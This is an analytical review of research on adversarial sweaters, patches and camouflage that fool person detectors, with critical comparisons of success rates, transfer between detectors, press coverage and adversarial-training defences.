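Here $p(r)$ is the detector's highest precision when it finds at least a share $r$ of the people. AP runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means that every person has a correct box and no wrong box scores higher than a correct one.

For printed patterns, Wu and colleagues also sorted the results into three outcomes, because AP doesn't measure how often a pattern works for a wearer. An attack is a success if the detector puts no box on the wearer, a partial success if a box covers less than half of the wearer, and a failure if the detector finds the wearer as usual. Unlike AP, these outcomes depend on the threshold.

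The two measures can disagree in either direction. Suppose that a detector runs on ten photographs, each showing one person in a patterned shirt.

| Boxes in each photograph | AP | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One correct box, above the threshold | 100 | 0% |
| One correct box, just below the threshold | 100 | 100% |
| One correct box, above the threshold, and a higher-scoring box around only the legs | 50 | 0% |

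If every correct box scores just below the threshold, the detector misses the wearer in all ten photographs, but AP stays at 100 because no wrong box scores higher than a correct one. Extra boxes around the legs halve AP because half of all the boxes are wrong, even though the detector still finds everyone.

### On screen

Wu and colleagues started each pattern as random noise, 250 by 150 pixels, and trained it on 10,000 photographs of people chosen at random from COCO. They attacked YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN with a 50-layer ResNet backbone. One version, R50-C4, proposes boxes using features at a single resolution, while the other, R50-FPN, uses features at several. The table gives each detector's average precision (AP) for people, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

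| Patch on each person | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Random noise | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Crop of a Seurat painting | 47.9 | 51.6 | 43.4 | 62.6 |
| Trained on R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Trained on R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
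| Trained on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |

The pattern trained on YOLOv2 cut that detector's AP from 63.6 to 10.7 and R50-FPN's from 82.2 to 21.5. Part of this drop comes from covering the body, because anything placed over someone's chest makes that person harder to detect. A plain grey patch lowered AP by 15.6 points for YOLOv2 and 32.2 for R50-FPN, and the pattern lowered it by another 37.3 and 28.5 points, respectively. By this measure, covering the body accounts for about 30% of the drop for YOLOv2 and more than half for R50-FPN.

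The split is approximate because grey's own appearance may also affect the detector. Random noise covers just as much of the body but lowered R50-FPN's AP by only 22.4 points. Wu and colleagues also searched for the single colour that most reduced YOLOv2's AP. It was no more effective than grey, leaving AP at 48.5.

The best pattern resembles a blurry crowd of people with umbrellas. To test whether any similar scene would work, the researchers tried a crop from Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*. The crop was 4.6 points more effective than grey against YOLOv2 but slightly less effective than grey against both versions of Faster R-CNN. The trained pattern beat the crop by more than 25 points on every detector, so its resemblance to a crowd explains little of its effectiveness.

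In a supplement, Wu and colleagues tested more controls on the Faster R-CNN models. Pictures of a cat and a dog left AP between 48.2 and 50.9, close to the result for grey. The "toaster" sticker of Brown and colleagues, who had not expected it to hide other objects from a detector, left AP at 51.9 on R50-C4 and 54.0 on R50-FPN, so it hid people less well than a grey rectangle. Another pattern made for classifiers did worse still, leaving AP above 61 on both models. The supplement also reports that removing the smoothness term from the cloak's loss made the R50-C4 pattern less effective, leaving AP at 26.9 instead of 24.5.

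### Transfer between detectors

Patterns trained on YOLO detectors worked well against Faster R-CNN, but patterns trained on Faster R-CNN worked much less well against YOLO. With the R50-C4 pattern, YOLOv3 still had an AP of 57.6, only eight points lower than with a grey patch. The R50-FPN pattern worked better, cutting YOLOv2's AP to 22.6 but YOLOv3's only to 40.2.

The YOLOv2 pattern damaged both Faster R-CNN models more than the patterns trained on those models did. This is surprising because an attacker with full access to a detector's weights should be able to find a pattern at least as good as any made for another detector. The Faster R-CNN patterns were therefore not the best possible, and their poor transfer may partly reflect weak optimization. Image size could be involved, since Wu and colleagues trained these patterns on images whose shorter side was 250 pixels but tested them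 at 800. They trained at the lower resolution because it had given stronger attacks. For the YOLO detectors, they used 640 by 640 pixels for both training and testing.

Wu and colleagues also retrained all four detectors from scratch, which kept the architectures but changed the weights. This is similar to attacking a camera when only its type of detector is known. The YOLOv2 pattern was even more effective on the retrained YOLOv2 than on the original, reducing AP from 62.7 to 7.5. The R50-FPN pattern was also more effective on its retrained copy. The researchers write that all patterns transferred well to retrained models, but YOLOv3 is a partial exception. Its pattern reduced AP to 17.8 on the original but only to 36.1 on the retrained copy, where the YOLOv2 pattern reduced it to 25.7.

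Training on several detectors at once helped less than one might expect. The pattern trained on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN together was slightly better than the YOLOv2 pattern against R50-C4, but worse against the other three detectors in the table. A pattern trained on an ensemble that included YOLOv3 lowered that detector's AP to 29.8, while the YOLOv2 pattern, which was trained without YOLOv3, lowered it to 18.1. Fine-tuning the YOLOv2 pattern on R50-FPN made it weaker against every detector in the table, including R50-FPN.

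The researchers then tested the patterns on six detectors that had not been used to train any of them. Some had larger backbones. Two were versions of Mask R-CNN, which also traces each object's outline, and one was the one-stage detector RetinaNet. Another, FCOS, uses no priors and predicts boxes directly from points in the image. All the trained patterns significantly lowered AP for people on all six.

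### Transfer to other photographs and objects

The patterns and the detectors were both trained on COCO images, so the patterns' success might have depended on quirks of that dataset. Wu and colleagues tested the patterns on two other datasets, Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes of everyday objects, and Inria, which contains images of people. They used the two Faster R-CNN architectures and, for one of the Inria tests, detectors trained on VOC instead of COCO. The patterns still caused large drops in detection performance, and this time the patterns trained on several detectors worked best. Detectors trained on VOC were easier to fool than those trained on COCO.

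They also tested whether a pattern trained to hide one kind of object hides others. They trained patterns on people, buses and horses, placed each on objects of all 20 classes in VOC, and measured AP for every class.

| Patch | People | Buses | Horses | Average of 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Plain grey | 35.8 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| Trained on people | 5.5 | 13.5 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
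| Trained on buses | 16.0 | 18.4 | 20.8 | 14.5 |
| Trained on horses | 16.0 | 26.4 | 27.9 | 15.9 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that patterns suppress many classes even when trained on one, and they included the grey patch to rule out covering as the cause. The grey results support this conclusion for the pattern trained on people, which suppressed all 20 classes more than grey did. The support is weak for the bus and horse patterns, because grey alone lowered the average from 75.4 to 18.0 and these patterns lowered it only two to four points more. The horse pattern hid horses less well than grey did.

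The researchers suggest that the pattern trained on people works so widely because people appear alongside most other kinds of object. Transfer between classes is also less surprising for a two-stage detector, because its first stage scores boxes on whether they contain an object of any class.

### Posters

In their first test outside the computer, Wu and colleagues printed ten posters and photographed people holding them at 15 places. At each place they photographed each poster four times, from two distances and with the poster held at two heights. This gave 60 photographs of each poster, or 600 of the 630 they took. The other 30 showed no poster.

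Four posters carried the patterns that had done well on screen: the YOLOv2 pattern, two ensemble patterns and the fine-tuned one. The three controls were the Seurat crop, a white sheet and the YOLOv2 pattern held upside down. The other three posters carried variants of the YOLOv2 pattern, one trained with simulated fabric warping, one trained on photographs in the Inria dataset, and one trained without random changes in light and angle.

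The trained patterns did better than the controls on both measures, and the YOLOv2 pattern lowered AP the most. The most informative control was the upside-down poster, which performed poorly even though it had the same colours, shapes and scale as the working pattern and covered the same part of the body. The pattern therefore exploits something specific the detector has learned, and a busy, colourful texture is not enough.

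All the patterns were less effective in print than on screen, although those that worked well on screen also tended to work well on posters. None of the printed patterns reduced the R50-FPN detector's accuracy much, even though it had fallen from 82.2 to 21.5 on screen. A large effect in a digital test therefore does not guarantee one in print.

FCOS was the easiest detector to fool with posters. It scores how close each point is to the centre of an object, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a poster interferes by covering the middle of the body. But the control posters also covered the middle of the body and did not fool FCOS, so the pattern must contribute too, even if covering the centre helps.

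The random changes in light and angle improved the pattern as measured by AP, but made less difference to its success rate. The version trained on the Inria dataset had a high success rate against YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors, so testing it only on YOLOv2 would have overstated how well it worked. Simulated warping made the pattern worse, although such training has little chance to help on a flat poster.

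### Paper dolls

Wu and colleagues considered three reasons why patterns weaken in the physical world. Cameras divide a scene into pixels and compress the result, which changes the pattern slightly. On screen, the software that inserts a pattern into an image leaves artefacts around its edges, which may help the attack. A large printed poster may also differ in colour and texture from the digital original.

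The researchers made what they called paper dolls so that they could test patterns without sewing a garment each time. They printed 20 photographs from COCO, laid small printed patterns over the people in them, and photographed the result. They crumpled some of the patterns first, to two different degrees, to imitate deformation that is hard to simulate.

Testing on dolls is much closer to the digital test than testing on posters, because the people come from the same dataset and the patterns are small and faithfully printed. If the posters' large format had caused most of the loss in effectiveness, the dolls should have done nearly as well as the digital patterns. But against YOLOv2, they did only slightly better than the posters. The researchers concluded that the main cause was the camera's imaging process, including pixelation, compression and image processing.

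This is a reasonable inference, but the test does not isolate the camera's effect. A paper pattern on a doll has a real edge, so the test also removes any help from digital edge artefacts. Printing can shift colours even when the result looks faithful. Photographing a print of an image with the pattern already digitally inserted would have kept the digital edges and shown how much they matter. The study used only 20 photographs and one detector.

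### Clothing

The final test used eight designs printed on clothing. Four carried the YOLOv2 pattern at two sizes, either once or with mirrored copies that covered the whole garment. The other four carried the fine-tuned pattern, two ensemble patterns and the pattern trained with simulated warping. Wu and colleagues photographed one person in each design at ten places, from the front and the back and at two distances, which makes 40 photographs of each design. They took 360 photographs in total, so the remaining 40 had no pattern.

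Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded against YOLOv2 about half of the time, but by that measure they did not transfer well to other detectors. AP fell more sharply, because detectors that did find the wearer tended to report several boxes around different parts of the body. These extra boxes lower AP without hiding anyone, so someone who wants to avoid being counted or followed would care more about the success rate. The extra boxes might still cause problems for a system that needs an accurate box, for example to track a person through a crowd.

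Larger patterns worked better than smaller ones. Covering the whole garment with mirrored copies of a pattern did not make it less effective, although the researchers had designed it to appear once. A manufacturer can therefore print continuous fabric without having to place a single image exactly on the chest.

Training with simulated warping made the patterns less effective on shirts, as it had on posters, even though it should have helped most on shirts because cloth creases.

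FCOS resisted the shirts well, reversing its earlier result with the posters. Wu and colleagues suggest that the shirts look more like the clothing in its training photographs than the posters do. A poster also hides the middle of the body, while a shirt is part of the person's appearance. Either difference could explain the change, and the researchers did not test them separately. The reversal shows that a poster is an unreliable substitute for a garment, even when both carry the same pattern.

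### How far to trust the figure of 50%

If the 40 photographs of each design were independent, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Pooling the 160 photographs of the four YOLOv2 designs would reduce the margin to about 8 points. The true margins are wider because the photographs come from ten places, and a background or type of light that suits the pattern affects every photograph taken there. Comparisons between designs, such as larger against smaller patterns, are less certain than the general finding that the shirts often worked.

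All the clothing results come from one wearer. How much a pattern stretches and how much of the body it covers depend on the person's build and the fit of the garment. The researchers took no photographs from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt lost much of its effect at only 30 degrees from the camera's line of sight.

The choice of threshold matters too. For YOLOv2, Wu and colleagues counted any box with a score above zero. For the other detectors they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on a set of ordinary COCO photographs. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

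$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

This is a fair way to set up a general-purpose detector, but a security company that would rather have false alarms than miss an intruder could choose a lower threshold, and some attacks counted as successes would then fail. YOLOv2's threshold was set by a different rule, which may explain part of the gap between its success rates and those of other detectors. The rate of about 50% also can't be ranked against the 57% that Xu and colleagues measured for their T-shirt, because they used video frames, a different threshold and a different definition of success.

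A success rate for single photographs also overstates how well a shirt would hide someone who stays in view. If a detector had an independent 50% chance of missing the wearer in each of four photographs, it would miss them in all four only one time in 16. That chance would be higher for neighbouring frames of a video, because the frames are similar and a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. But the detector would still have many chances to find someone walking past.

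### From half the time to "invisible"

Journalists covered the sweater in 2019 and again, more widely, in 2022. The strongest claims about it came partly from the researchers. A joking caption in the paper, repeated on the University of Maryland project page, describes a warm pullover with patterns that "evade most common object detectors". But the demonstration beside the caption used only YOLOv2, and the patterns transferred poorly to other detectors in the clothing tests.

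In 2019, Synced reported in *Personal Invisibility Cloak Stymies People Detectors* that the sweatshirts hid their wearers from the detectors used in public surveillance systems at the time. Wu and colleagues had tested research detectors that anyone can download, not a working surveillance system. Synced gave no success rate, but said the attacks were less reliable than attacks on classifiers.

The magazine OneZero reported that the sweatshirt cut the detector's ability to find the wearer from nearly 100% to 50%. It also pointed out that the researchers had used open-source detectors rather than the products of surveillance firms such as NEC, and that hiding from a person detector does not defeat face recognition. A Chinese site reposted the article with a translation as *这些帽衫使您“看不见”某些监视算法*.

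Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras* was the most sceptical. It dealt mainly with the T-shirt of Xu and colleagues and with the printed shirts then sold online. Xue Lin, who helped design that T-shirt, doubted the commercial products because even her team's optimized design worked less than 60% of the time. Heikki Huttunen of the University of Tampere told Quartz that a company could collect pictures of people in such shirts and retrain its detector within days. He added that an attacker with access to the new detector could then make another pattern, because Lin's team and the Maryland group had both published methods for doing so.

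The 2022 articles reported no new tests. Gareth Halfacree's *This Real-Life "Invisibility Cloak" Hides You From Person-Detecting Machine Learning Models*, on the electronics site Hackster, described the wearer as "entirely invisible" to a detection model and gave the success rate, about 50%, near the end of the article. PetaPixel's *Real-Life ‘Invisibility Cloak’ Stops AI Cameras From Recognizing People* followed the same order and credited Hackster for the figure. It misdescribed the method, calling the sweater's print the "opposite" of a pattern that helps a detector recognize people. Its quotations from the project page differ from the original and describe the "stay-dry" lining as "waterproof".

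Hackaday avoided the word "invisible" and wrote that the pattern "mostly prevents" recognition, which still overstates a success rate of about half. It described the research as a search for weaknesses in machine learning, not an attempt at a practical cloak, although the project page lists a wearable cloak as the final goal. One Hackaday reader objected that the detector in the demonstration picture had also missed three people who were not wearing the sweater, which is why the study's control photographs matter. Another pointed a camera at the picture, and a box appeared around the wearer's face.

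## Adversarial clothing and detectors since 2020

The Maryland sweatshirts hid their wearer from YOLOv2 about half of the time. Several later designs reached success rates above 80% with real clothes, mainly because they covered more of the body and were developed using more realistic simulations of cloth and movement. The rates are hard to compare because each research group chose its own detectors, camera positions and definition of a miss.

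### Folds, curves and partly covered patterns

Xue, He and colleagues (2020), in *3D Invisible Cloak*, printed patterns on clothes to hide people from YOLOv2. While optimizing the patterns, they simulated wrinkles, the body's curves, changes in angle and objects blocking part of the view. They counted a photograph as a success if YOLOv2 did not report the wearer as a person, even if it reported a teddy bear instead, as it did with their main designs.

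They took 100 photographs of people in the clothes at each combination of distance and angle. Averaged over angles up to 30 degrees, the best design succeeded 93% of the time outdoors and 95% indoors at three metres. At four metres, the rates fell to 69% outdoors and 61% indoors. The 100% success rate in the abstract is for the most favourable combination of distance and angle.

The simulated folds and curves helped, but less than the headline suggests. At three metres and 15 degrees, the design that used all of them succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 87% for the design that used none. The abstract's 77% success rate for people moving in videos comes from the design without simulated folds, so it doesn't show how well the best design works on moving people.

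Xue and colleagues also stuck black squares on the best design to see how much of it had to stay visible. It still worked with 20% of its area covered but failed at 22%. The pattern measured 29 by 43 centimetres, so a forearm held across the chest could hide about a fifth of it. Another version, trained to work when partly covered, succeeded 81% of the time behind objects such as a tree or a laptop.

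### Patterns that work from every side

Hu and colleagues designed AdvTexture in 2022 to keep clothing effective when the wearer turns. It is a continuous fabric pattern in which any visible piece should work. They had a tailor make T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the fabric.

Hu and colleagues filmed three people wearing the clothes as they turned slowly in a circle two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, and took 192 frames of each garment. They counted a frame as a success if the detector produced no box above the confidence threshold that overlapped the wearer's true box by more than half. They then averaged the success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the results for worn clothes.

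| Detector | Random colours | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| YOLOv3, with images shrunk by half | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.0% | 85.5% |

Against YOLOv2, AdvTexture worked almost every time from the front and the back, and less often from the side, where the camera sees less cloth. The older patches by Thys and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues worked when the wearer faced the camera but lost their effect as the wearer turned. Repeating those patches across the garment helped, but their success rates stayed below 50% at almost every angle.

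Success also depended on the amount of cloth. The attack succeeded 89.3% of the time with a dress and 77.1% with a T-shirt, but only 28.7% with a skirt. Researchers have since used such clothing to test detectors equipped with defenses, as in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025).

### Camouflage, and a stricter definition of a miss

AdvTexture is bright and conspicuous, so four of its designers helped develop AdvCaT, which looks like ordinary camouflage. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) describes the design and a survey in which 93 people looked at pictures of eight T-shirts and rated how natural each looked on a scale from 1 to 7. AdvCaT scored 4.89, while the two shirts with common patterns scored 5.05 and 6.08. The five other adversarial designs scored significantly lower than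 AdvCaT.

The AdvCaT researchers also found that the usual definition of a miss can include cases where the detector reports a person but draws the box badly. Suppose a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector draws a box around it that is the same height but three times as wide. The boxes share 20,000 of the 60,000 pixels they cover, an overlap of one third, so this counts as a miss if a detection requires an overlap of one half. Wu and colleagues had listed badly placed boxes separately, as partial successes.

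The next table shows how much this matters for Faster R-CNN. It gives success rates in simulation, with patterns placed on a computer model of a person.

| Pattern covering the garment | Detection requires overlap of 0.5 | Overlap of 0.3 | Overlap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.10% | 1.04% | 1.02% |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues, repeated | 85.97% | 75.80% | 72.27% |
| AdvTexture | 99.98% | 87.05% | 21.73% |
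| AdvCaT | 99.52% | 99.40% | 99.21% |

AdvTexture mostly made Faster R-CNN draw boxes of the wrong size. This casts doubt on AdvTexture's 93.0% success rate with worn clothes, which was also measured at an overlap threshold of 0.5. But the problem depends on the detector. In a later simulation with YOLOv3, AdvTexture's success rate fell only from 82.3% at a threshold of 0.5 to 80.7% at 0.1.

The researchers tested AdvCaT on worn clothes using the stricter overlap threshold of 0.1. Three people wore clothes designed to fool Faster R-CNN, and the detector missed them 85.94% of the time, but it never missed them in random camouflage. A version designed without simulating how cloth stretches and folds succeeded only 19.27% of the time, so the simulation accounted for most of the attack's success. Success also depended on distance, and the researchers report only that it stayed above 61.5% within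 four metres.

AdvCaT transferred unevenly between detectors in simulation. The pattern made for Faster R-CNN succeeded 92.22% of the time against Mask R-CNN, a closely related model, but 23.26% of the time against YOLOv3. It succeeded 65.11% of the time against Deformable DETR, which uses the transformer architecture best known from language models.

### Whole outfits in moving video

Most researchers had optimized adversarial clothing patterns on separate images. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, optimized a shirt, trousers and a hat together over simulated videos of a person walking. They gave more weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident that a person was present.

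Zhou and colleagues designed the outfit to fool YOLOv3 and counted a frame as a miss if the detector's confidence was below 0.3 or its box overlapped the wearer by less than 0.1. In simulation, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 94.7% of frames. To test the outfit when worn, they filmed clips of about three seconds, indoors and outdoors, from all sides, with the camera 2.5 to 3 metres above the ground. They also counted the clips in which the detector missed the wearer in every frame.

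| Worn outfit | Frames missed | Clips with no detection at all |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Without the hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Optimized on separate frames | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Designed without realistic cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% |

The test used 48 clips of each outfit. Optimizing over whole videos raised the share of missed frames by 15 points and the number of clips without any detection from 2 (4.2%) to 19 (39.6%).

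Part of the 86.2% may come from the camera's angle, which was about 65 degrees downward, because detectors learn mostly from pictures taken nearer eye level. In simulation, a rival pattern called F&F fooled YOLOv3 in 7.3% of frames at 40 degrees and in 52.5% at 70 degrees, which suggests that YOLOv3 detects people less reliably from steep angles whatever they wear. The results don't include ordinary clothing, so they don't show how often the detector would have missed the person anyway. The differences between the four outfits are better evidence, because Zhou and colleagues filmed all of them under the same conditions.

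### Designs from 2026

Cameras on drones see people at changing sizes and angles. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage for this setting, with colours matched to the surroundings. In simulation, they counted a success when the detector produced no person box with at least 0.5 confidence and an overlap of 0.1. A pattern made for Faster R-CNN succeeded 93.02% of the time against that detector, 66.10% against YOLOv8 and 56.34% against YOLOv9. Training the pattern without varying the sizes of people lowered its success rate against Faster R-CNN to 58.96%.

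A pattern made for YOLOv8 did only slightly better against YOLOv8, at 66.86%, and reached only 13.64% against YOLOv9. As with the Maryland patterns for Faster R-CNN, knowing the target's weights did not guarantee a better pattern.

To test the clothes when worn, Yan and colleagues used a drone to film one person changing posture outdoors. They ran the video through five detectors and counted the frames in which each found nobody. They published the rates only as a graph, from which they concluded that the clothes stay effective as pose, angle and distance change, but a test with one wearer is weak evidence for that.

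*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from small tiles, optimizing their shapes and arrangement together. The abstract reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors, apparently in simulation. The simulations placed a computer model of a person in street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and darkness. The figure matches the rate Zhou and colleagues reported for worn clothing only by coincidence.

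In simulation, AdvTiles succeeded against YOLOv5 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the older AdvTexture repeated over the whole outfit. This difference is within the variation between runs, so the main advantage of AdvTiles would be its appearance. Wang and colleagues describe AdvTiles as natural-looking, but their main results include no human ratings.

Distance weakened AdvTiles more than its success rate alone indicates. Between three and nine metres, that rate fell from 95.9% to 60.8%, while the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2% because distant people are harder to detect in any clothes. The optimized pattern's advantage therefore shrank from 79 points to 29.

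Wang and colleagues also had the clothes made and report that they fooled the detector more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect in the same test. The researchers do not state which detector they used or how many people wore the clothes, so the result is hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Older patterns on newer detectors

Several of these groups tested older patterns on newer detectors. They used the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues and later clothing, but not the Maryland patterns. The most direct measurements are in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025). Bagley and colleagues digitally added the 2019 patch, which was made for YOLOv2, to photographs of people and measured average precision. The test is designed so that each detector scores 100 without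 a patch, as in the patch's original test.

| Detector | Random patch | Patch of Thys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.23 | 24.97 |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | 91.89 | 34.55 |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 88.40 | 80.65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 |
| DETR, a transformer detector | 77.68 | 51.22 |

The patch kept most of its effect on the smallest YOLOv5, but on the largest it lowered average precision by only eight points more than random noise did. Both are YOLOv5 models, so a detector's size can matter more than its generation. On DETR, the patch lowered average precision by 26 points more than noise did.

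This effect was much weaker in the physical world. Bagley and colleagues also tested transfer between detectors with physical patches but wrote that the results were "not good enough to be reported". In their other physical tests, they attacked YOLOv2 itself, using a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities to keep pose and position constant. The effect generally weakened as the distance increased from two to nine metres, but with large, irregular jumps. In tests with real people, the 2019 patch and a newer one designed to work at different distances both usually failed when the person shifted or rotated the patch.

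Wang and colleagues put the 2019 patch on a simulated person seen from all sides. YOLOv5 missed that person 12.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a person in random camouflage. When they repeated the patch over the whole outfit, the miss rate rose to 62.1%. In this test, the old pattern could still fool the newer detector, but a single copy on the chest was too small or too often out of view.

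Two groups retested AdvTexture and AdvCaT in simulation. Zhou and colleagues used versions made for YOLOv3, and Yan and colleagues used versions made for Faster R-CNN.

| Pattern | YOLOv8, Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv8, Yan and colleagues | YOLOv9, Yan and colleagues | Deformable DETR, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 55.0% | 39.4% | 12.2% | 86.3% |
| AdvCaT | 40.1% | 15.8% | 0.1% | 18.0% |

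The two groups' results for YOLOv8 differ by 16 to 24 points, so a single retest doesn't reliably show how much of a pattern's effect remains. Both groups were also comparing their own designs with rivals. Yan and colleagues measured 3.64% for AdvCaT against Faster R-CNN, the detector it was made for, while its designers had measured 99.21% in simulation with the same overlap rule. The poses and camera angles in the newer test may explain some of this difference, but so could a flawed reproduction of AdvCaT.

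Newer patterns can fool newer detectors. When worn, the outfit Zhou and colleagues designed to fool YOLOv3 fooled YOLOv8 in 84.1% of frames and Deformable DETR in 62.8%. In simulation, an AdvTiles pattern designed to fool YOLOv8 succeeded 63.2% of the time against YOLO26, a detector released in 2026.

### From a missed box to an undetected person

In the clips of Zhou and colleagues, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames. In 39.6% of the three-second clips, it missed the wearer in all of the roughly 180 frames. This would almost never happen if misses were independent, so misses in neighbouring frames are strongly linked. In the other clips, about three in five, YOLOv3 detected the wearer at least once. In the tenth of frames where it was most confident, its average confidence was 0.52, well above the threshold of 0.3.

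Whether one detection is enough to expose someone depends on the rest of the system. Many systems use a tracker, which links boxes from frame to frame and estimates where a person is when a box is briefly missing. A tracker can fill in scattered misses, but not if the detector misses the person the whole time they are in view. But an operator who wants few false alarms may ignore a person who appears in only one or two frames. The clothing studies measured detections without a tracker, so their rates can't show which effect is larger.

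If two cameras each had an independent 39.6% chance of missing the wearer for a whole clip, both would miss them about 16% of the time. The real figure could be higher, since the same clothes might fool both cameras, or lower if one had a clear view of the wearer's side. None of the tests with people wearing the clothes combined results from several cameras filming the same person.

Cameras also differ in how they record colour and fine detail. Bagley and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of camera significantly affected how well a patch worked, and Wu and colleagues had attributed much of the loss in effectiveness between their digital and printed patterns to the camera. Zhou and colleagues recorded all their clips at the same resolution and resized them for each detector. Their results therefore show how well the outfit works against other detectors, but provide little evidence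 about other cameras.

Thermal infrared cameras record heat, so a printed colour may hardly appear in their images. The tests of worn clothing described here used ordinary visible-light images, and success in them is not evidence that the clothing would work against a thermal camera. Wang and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 and 2026 on patches or clothing for use against detectors that combine visible and infrared images.

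Covering more of the body helps the wearer evade detectors, and covering the head seems especially important. When Zhou and colleagues removed the hat from their outfit, the number of clips without a detection fell from 19 to 6. They suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to recognize and locate a person.

None of these designs makes its wearer hard for other people to see. The 93 volunteers in the AdvCaT study judged pictures of T-shirts, so their judgments show whether a shirt looks odd but not whether a guard watching a screen would notice its wearer. Yan and colleagues used a computer to score how closely their camouflage matched the colours of its surroundings. Their matching method raised the score from 64% to 75%, but they did not ask anyone to find the wearer.

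The tests of worn clothing also used research detectors, not working surveillance systems. Xue and colleagues assumed that an attacker can easily find out what type of detector a deployed system uses, but did not test this.

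## Whether person detectors can be protected

Most of the clothing tests used detectors with no defence against adversarial patterns. Adversarial training is an obvious remedy, since free training made it possible for classifiers with little extra computation in 2019. But it usually prepares a network for slight changes to every pixel, while a printed pattern makes large changes in one part of the picture.

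A linear model gives a rough comparison between whole-image and patch attacks. At ε = 4, a whole-image attack can move every pixel by 4 levels. A patch attack can move the pixels inside the patch by up to 255 levels, or about 128 on average, because some pixels are already near the limit in the useful direction. If the model's weights are about equally large everywhere, a patch covering 3% of the image can change the output as much as the whole-image attack, and one covering 10% can change it three times as much.

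Adversarial training at ε = 4 may still give some protection against a printed patch, because it makes the output less sensitive to each pixel. The patch is also limited because its pattern can't be tailored to a single picture. Real detectors aren't linear, so only tests can show how much protection the training gives.

### Adversarial training for detectors

A detector learns from two losses. The classification loss measures whether it names each object correctly, and the localization loss measures how well its boxes fit. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that an attack on either loss also damages the other task, because both tasks use the same backbone. But the two gradients often point in different directions, so the losses can interfere with each other when an attack combines them. Zhang and Wang therefore attacked them separately:

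1. Add random noise within the budget to a training image.
2. Take one FGSM step from the noisy image to raise the classification loss.
3. Take another step from the same noisy image to raise the localization loss.
4. Keep whichever altered image has the higher total loss.
5. Update the detector's weights to lower the total loss on that image.

This takes about three backward passes for each weight update. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) instead uses one perturbation to raise both losses for all the objects in an image, with weights that balance common and rare classes. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) adds a component that distinguishes attacked images from ordinary ones, so the detector can process them differently.

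Earlier evaluations overstated the robustness of these methods. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, point out that those evaluations used attack steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. They retested the methods on Pascal VOC at ε = 8 with 20 steps of 2 levels each. Under an attack on its classification loss, the 2022 detector's AP fell from the reported 41.5 to 0.7, below the 1.3 of a detector with no defence. Its added component detected large perturbation steps but missed a series of small ones. The other two methods kept an AP of about 20, but so did a detector trained against the plain sum of the two losses, so training against more elaborate attacks had added little.

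### Detectors hardened with minibatch replay

Li, Chen and Hu then used free training, replaying each minibatch four times with the detector's total loss in place of the classifier's. They started from a backbone that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet, and updated it at a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the detector to preserve its robustness.

The table gives AP on COCO, averaged over all 80 classes. The attack is PGD-20 on the classification loss at ε = 4. FCOS is the detector without priors that Wu and colleagues tested, and DN-DETR is a transformer detector.

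| Detector | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Unaltered images, free training | Attacked images, ordinary training | Attacked images, free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 | 49.3 | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| FCOS | 60.9 | 46.6 | 1.4 | 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 | 49.1 | 0.2 | 27.7 |

The free-trained detectors lost 13 to 14 points on unaltered images, and detection of small objects suffered most. On a stricter version of AP, Faster R-CNN's score for small objects in these images fell from 24.3 to 15.0. This matters for surveillance because distant people appear small in the image.

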